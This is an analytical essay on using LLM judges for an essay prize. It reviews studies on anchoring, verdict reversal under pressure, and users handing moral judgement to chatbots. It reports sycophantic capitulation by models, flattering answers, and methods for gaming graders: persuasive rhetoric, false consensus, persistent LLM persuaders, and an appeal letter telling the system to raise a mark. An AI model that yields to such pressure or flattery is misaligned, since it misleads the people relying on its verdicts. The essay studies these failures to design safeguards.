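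Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when that advice was wrong, though it still influenced them.

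The drawback is that the chair has to read each essay before looking at its score, so she loses much of the time the system was meant to save. Dietz adds that people who score without help struggle to express a complex rubric in one number, interpret the rubric differently, and change their criteria as they go. The chair could reduce these problems by writing down only which of two finalists she prefers and why before opening the system's reasons. She would still have a record of what she thought before the system could influence her.

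### Choosing what people review

People can also review fewer cases if software picks out the ones that need attention. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) studied how to find these cases by looking for inconsistency between judges. In their experiment, 643 people estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. One group reviewed their estimates one at a time, without help. Another did the same but also saw a pricing model's estimates. A third saw 15 pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from how a model predicted most people would.

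The people who saw these pairs changed more of their answers than people who reviewed their estimates without help. Their final estimates were also more accurate and closer to one another's. The pricing model's advice had a larger effect, but training such a model requires real prices, whereas the pairs required only other people's comparisons. A fourth group saw pairs chosen the same way and also learned that most people disagreed with them. This information made no significant difference.

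Because the method doesn't need a right answer, a foundation could use it for essays. But Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that in a subjective task, one could claim only that the method improves consistency, not accuracy. The majority's ordering was a useful guide to true apartment prices, but for essays it may reflect only the majority's taste. Showing a judge only the pairs on which she disagrees with other people puts pressure on her to conform, even if nobody tells her why she is seeing them.

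The foundation could avoid this pressure by comparing the judge's decisions with her own earlier ones. Suppose she said on Monday that one essay was more original than another, but on Thursday gave the second a higher score for originality. The software could show her both judgements so that she can choose which she stands by. This would target the variation within a single judge, the only part of the noise that everyone can agree is error.

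### Writing criteria instead of approving scores

Reviewers are less exposed to anchoring if they tell the system what to look for instead of approving its scores. Dietz proposes that experts list the pieces of information that matter for a request, and that an LLM then does the repetitive reading needed to find them in each answer. Dietz helped develop this approach, and the article gives no results for it.

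The other evidence for it is mixed. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites several studies, some of them on essay marking, in which LLM scores agreed meaningfully with human scores when the criteria were explicit. But in the British university trial described earlier, giving the models the full rubric helped none of them. The meta-analysis suggests that people and AI might do better if they did separate parts of a task, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The average gain in those three was small and very uncertain (g = 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87).

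Lists of required content also suit some criteria better than others. The committee can tell the system to check that an essay answers the set question, deals with an obvious objection and quotes its sources accurately. But the committee can't list the new idea that would make an essay original, because it doesn't know that idea yet. Its members would have to read the essays to look for originality, preferably before anyone has seen the system's scores.

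## Whose corrections should count, and when should the system hold its verdict?

An entrant who objects to her score may have read her essay more carefully than anyone on the committee, but she also has a stake in the result. A foundation that hears objections has to decide both whether a proposed change would improve the judgement and what each person is entitled to change.

### A reader, an organiser and an entrant

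Suppose a reader asks an AI system to recommend a novel, and it suggests one that is 900 pages long. She replies that she can't stand long books. The system should drop the suggestion without asking her to justify her objection, because her own taste is the standard. She may change the verdict, the criteria and the weights as often as she likes. She could still be wrong about what she will enjoy, so a good system might mention that she loved two long novels last year. If she says no again, it should suggest something else. But her authority only covers what she likes. If she had asked whether the novel was well written, her dislike of long books would be no reason to think less of the prose.

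The chair of the prize committee judges on the foundation's behalf, and her decisions bind entrants who relied on the announced criteria. She may therefore clarify midway through judging that originality includes new uses of old evidence, if she applies this to every essay, but she may not replace the criterion with one she prefers. If she proposed the change after seeing that it would put her favourite essay first, entrants have reason to doubt her motives, even if the change is sensible.

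An entrant is entitled to have the announced standard applied correctly. She can point out that the system misread a quotation or mistook a deliberate dialogue for confused writing. She can't change how the criteria are weighted to suit her essay, and her wish for a higher mark is no reason to raise it. Her reasons can still be good even though she has an interest in the result, because whether a passage is a dialogue doesn't depend on who points it out.

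The two stages of judgement that Cao and colleagues describe roughly match these entitlements. An entrant may dispute how the system perceived her essay, while the foundation decides how much each quality counts. A reader choosing for herself controls both. Because judges agree much more about perception than about priorities, an entrant's objection about perception will often have an answer that other readers would accept. The division isn't perfect, since an entrant could fairly complain about the weights if the foundation had announced originality as its main criterion and then given it almost no weight.

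### A judge that always gives way

Suppose Essay A's author tells the system that she deserves first place, and the system agrees. Essay B's author then makes the same claim, and the system moves Essay B to first. The verdict now depends on who objected last rather than on the essays, so the foundation can't use it to tell which essay is better. A system is judging only if it can reject an objection. The system was right to give way at once to the reader choosing a novel, because she was the only authority on the question.

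A system that changes its verdict under pressure can also hide who made the decision. If the chair prefers Essay B and overrules the system, the record will show that the system chose A and she chose B, and anyone can ask her why. If she instead keeps telling the system that B is better until it agrees, the record will show two judges in agreement when only she made the decision. A well-designed system would therefore let her overrule its verdict but keep its own assessment on file, and would revise that assessment only if she gave a relevant reason.

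### How often LLM judges change their verdicts

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested how easily nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would change a verdict. Each model first judged a case without pressure, then faced ten rounds of challenge. In the scripted versions, the challenger expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to expert authority or falsely claimed that independent reviewers all disagreed. In another version, a second LLM read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each round.

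Most of the tasks had known answers, such as whether a person or a machine had written a text. In the two kinds that didn't, the models judged how much a chatbot's reply to a political prompt hedged, or whether it amounted to a refusal. The table gives the average share of verdicts that had changed after ten rounds. On the five-point scale, a small shift such as from 4 to 3 didn't count as a change.

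| Task and scale | Mild doubt | Counter-argument | Expert authority | False consensus | LLM persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging, two options | 11.9% | 30.1% | 39.1% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Hedging, 1 to 5 | 12.9% | 11.3% | 16.1% | 31.6% | 71.9% |
| Refusal, two options | 26.9% | 36.0% | 40.7% | 69.2% | 67.7% |
| Refusal, 1 to 5 | 27.3% | 22.6% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 64.8% |

Chance variation explains little of this. Across all the tasks, the models changed only 2–9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions or reversed the order of two arguments.

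Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show, so a foundation's choice of model could matter a great deal. On the two-option hedging task, averaged over all the kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept its verdict 88.5% of the time and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 12.5%. *Jagged Judges* states in its abstract that every model is unstable and that the LLM persuader changed 62–91% of verdicts. Those figures match the lowest and highest task averages, so they aren't a range across models.

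On the tasks with known answers, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure and 70% of those under the LLM persuader were away from the right answer. These figures are weaker evidence of corruption than they seem, because if a judge starts out right on 60% of cases and reverses its two-option verdicts at random, 60% of the reversals will be mistakes. The results do show that the pressure seldom helped the models find their own errors.

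The researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety task, the share of verdicts that scripted pressure changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the LLM persuader was about as successful as on the borderline cases. The researchers did not compare the models with people, and a committee member might also give way after ten rounds of argument. None of the tasks involved aesthetic judgement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

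Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on the grader. *FIGS* (2026) applied an older test to 400 exchanges in which someone had challenged a model's answer. The test flagged 93 as sycophantic with one LLM as the grader and 40 with another. In a fuller reading, the study's own LLM judge found no sycophancy in 56 of the 93 and 20 of the 40, but it also found milder cases that the older test had missed. Changed verdicts are easier to count than sycophancy, but some may be reasonable responses to a good argument.

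### New reasons and more pressure

A judge revises for a reason when an objection contains new information about the essay or the standard, and under pressure when the objection shows only that the person is unhappy, important or persistent. In every row of the table above, a false claim of consensus changed more verdicts than a counterargument did.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tried to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of being challenged. Eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers then presented a conflicting answer from another model in different ways. When it came with full reasoning as a user's rebuttal, the models adopted it 56.1% of the time on average. When they saw the two answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one, they chose the conflicting answer 43.6% of the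 time. GPT-4o mini was the only model that adopted the conflicting answer less often when it came as a rebuttal.

The models switched most often, 84.5% of the time, after the bare assertion "The answer should be C". They switched only 24.1% of the time after a more formal message that gave the answer without any reasoning. However, the formal message also included an instruction to take their earlier analysis into account, which probably explains some of the difference.

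Faced with the bare assertion, the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers (92.9%) than of their right ones (75.7%). But the experiment started with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes a judge that gives way easily look better than it would if most of its answers were right. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of 100 cases, and someone contradicts all 100 verdicts with a bare assertion. At these rates, the judge would correct about 9 mistakes and spoil about 68 right answers. With the side-by-side comparison, it would correct about 6 and spoil about 28.

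These questions had right answers, so the rates may not hold for essays, but the foundation could easily borrow the side-by-side method. A member of staff could reduce each objection to its reason, leaving out the entrant's status, her disappointment and how many times she has written. In a new session, the system would then weigh that reason beside its first assessment. The foundation could also test the system with an objection that doesn't apply, such as claiming that the muddled section is a deliberate dialogue when the essay contains no dialogue. If the score still rises, the system is responding to being challenged.

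Reasons and pressure are harder to separate when people's reactions are part of what the system is judging. If the question is whether a remark was insulting, the fact that it hurt the person it was aimed at is evidence. If three experienced readers did find an essay original, the committee would have a reason to look again. The claim of consensus in *Jagged Judges* was a bad reason because it was false. A committee can check such a claim by asking for the reviewers' names, but an LLM judge in a closed conversation usually can't.

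### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, treats factual and subjective questions differently. The facts in an answer shouldn't vary with the user's stated opinion. On a subjective question, the model can explain how it interpreted the question and give its reasons. If someone asks for criticism of their work, the model should offer something useful even if they are hoping for praise.

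OpenAI has since revised the document, according to company announcements reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would presumably cover an invented consensus. A larger revision on 29 October reorganised the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and faithfulness to intent could conflict if the chair wants the system to endorse a winner it ranked third, but letting her overrule it openly would satisfy both.

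Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to flatter people and to give honest assessments tactfully. On contested political and moral topics, it compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different views. By default, Claude should present the main positions fairly and not volunteer its own opinion. This applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and Claude should still state plain facts clearly. Such reticence suits a chatbot that talks to millions of people better than a prize judge, who has to reach a verdict. A foundation that used Claude to judge a prize would need to instruct it to choose and give it the standard to apply.

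Both documents also rank the people who may instruct a model, and they treat instructions inside a shared document as information, not as commands. If an appeal letter reads "raise this mark to 9", the system therefore learns what the entrant wants but does not have to change the score. But if the foundation lets entrants argue with the system in a chat, they become its users, and the model may try to please them. It would be safer to have entrants write to the foundation.

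Written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. According to Releasebot, OpenAI announced an update for some ChatGPT users to make GPT-6 less flattering on the day of the October revision.

### When people hand over their own judgement

Sycophantic models adopt their users' views too easily, but users can also defer too readily to a model, even on questions where their own values should decide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

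In this study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Researchers usually can't see someone's real values in a chat, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For value judgements, the potential is mild if a user occasionally asks for the model's opinion on values. It is moderate if she regularly lets the model decide what is right or wrong, and severe if she systematically hands over her moral judgement, for example by saying that she trusts only the model's ethical guidance.

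According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases of each kind appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, at about 8%. These are rough estimates because Claude models classified the conversations. Over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels.

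In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed it. The model most often judged people in the user's life, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". The partner is then the decision subject, but he can't contest a verdict he never hears about. The model also has only the user's account, so it may repeat the user's opinion as if it were an independent judgement.

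In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that a user had actually made a value judgement or acted against her own values, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. Training a model to earn approval could therefore reward it for taking over people's judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people should prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

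The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in its main sample. It could confirm a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so the true number is unknown. Sharma and colleagues accept that asking for a verdict isn't harmful in itself. Someone who asks which of two novels to read on a train loses nothing by following the advice. A person deciding whether to leave her husband has more reason to work out what she wants first, and being able to correct the system would help her little if she never thought to do it. For such questions, the system could ask what matters to her before it offers an opinion.

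### Writing for the judge

Entrants can influence a verdict before they can appeal it. If the foundation publishes its criteria, an honest entrant can use them to decide to spend her last week on clarity, but a strategic entrant can also use them to choose which qualities to imitate. The sentence "No previous writer has considered this" may help readers see what is new in an original essay, or it may be an attempt to earn marks for originality in an unoriginal one.

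LLM judges are vulnerable to this. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive language, based on Aristotle's account of rhetoric, to flawed solutions without changing their content. The judges often gave them higher scores. In pairwise comparisons, the additions could reverse a judge's original preference for the better solution, and combining techniques increased the effect. Persuasive language is harder to police in an essay, which is supposed to persuade. The foundation could still distinguish between persuading readers of the essay's thesis and persuading them that the essay deserves a prize. Software could remove claims that the essay deserves a prize and re-score it to see whether its mark falls.

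Keeping the criteria secret would make gaming harder, but honest entrants would have to guess what the committee wants, and losers would have no announced standard to appeal to. As a compromise, the foundation could publish the criteria and their weights but keep the exact instructions to the model private until after the award, so that entrants couldn't write to fit them. Giving an outside lawyer a sealed copy before the deadline would keep the foundation from quietly changing the instructions once it knew who would benefit.

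The weights can also come from past decisions. Cao and colleagues learned new weights from reference judgements so that a model's choices would move closer to a chosen standard. A committee could rank last year's essays, fit weights to that ranking and announce them before this year's competition opens. If the committee later had to clarify a criterion, entrants could check the system's record of changes to see whether the clarification had favoured anyone.

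Even with fixed criteria, people can game the appeals. *Jagged Judges* raises the possibility that an LLM acting for an affected person could argue with an automated judge, and its results suggest that persistent arguing would change more verdicts. On five-point scales, the LLM persuader had changed 10.2% of verdicts after one round and 44.5% after ten. The foundation should therefore allow each entrant only one written objection. It should also check whether a successful objection applies to other essays, because otherwise the people most willing to complain will gain at the expense of the rest.

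### When to delay the result

A system can keep its assessment and still wait for a person to review it before the verdict takes effect. The reader choosing a novel needs no delay, because she can put the book down. A prize is harder to take back, so the foundation has good reason to announce a provisional winner, hear objections for two weeks and only then pay. A benefit claimant might go hungry during a similar delay, so the agency could pay her at once and review the decision afterwards, as long as it didn't make her repay money she had already spent on food.

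A close result is another reason to wait. *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among its nine models, before anyone challenged them, was the best predictor of whether a verdict would change under pressure. The average strength of the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for inconsistency when a single model repeated its judgement. The foundation could run several models on its finalists and hold the result for the committee whenever the models disagree. It should also hold the result when an objection contains a new reason that could change the winner, and let a committee member who hasn't seen the revised scores decide whether the reason is good.
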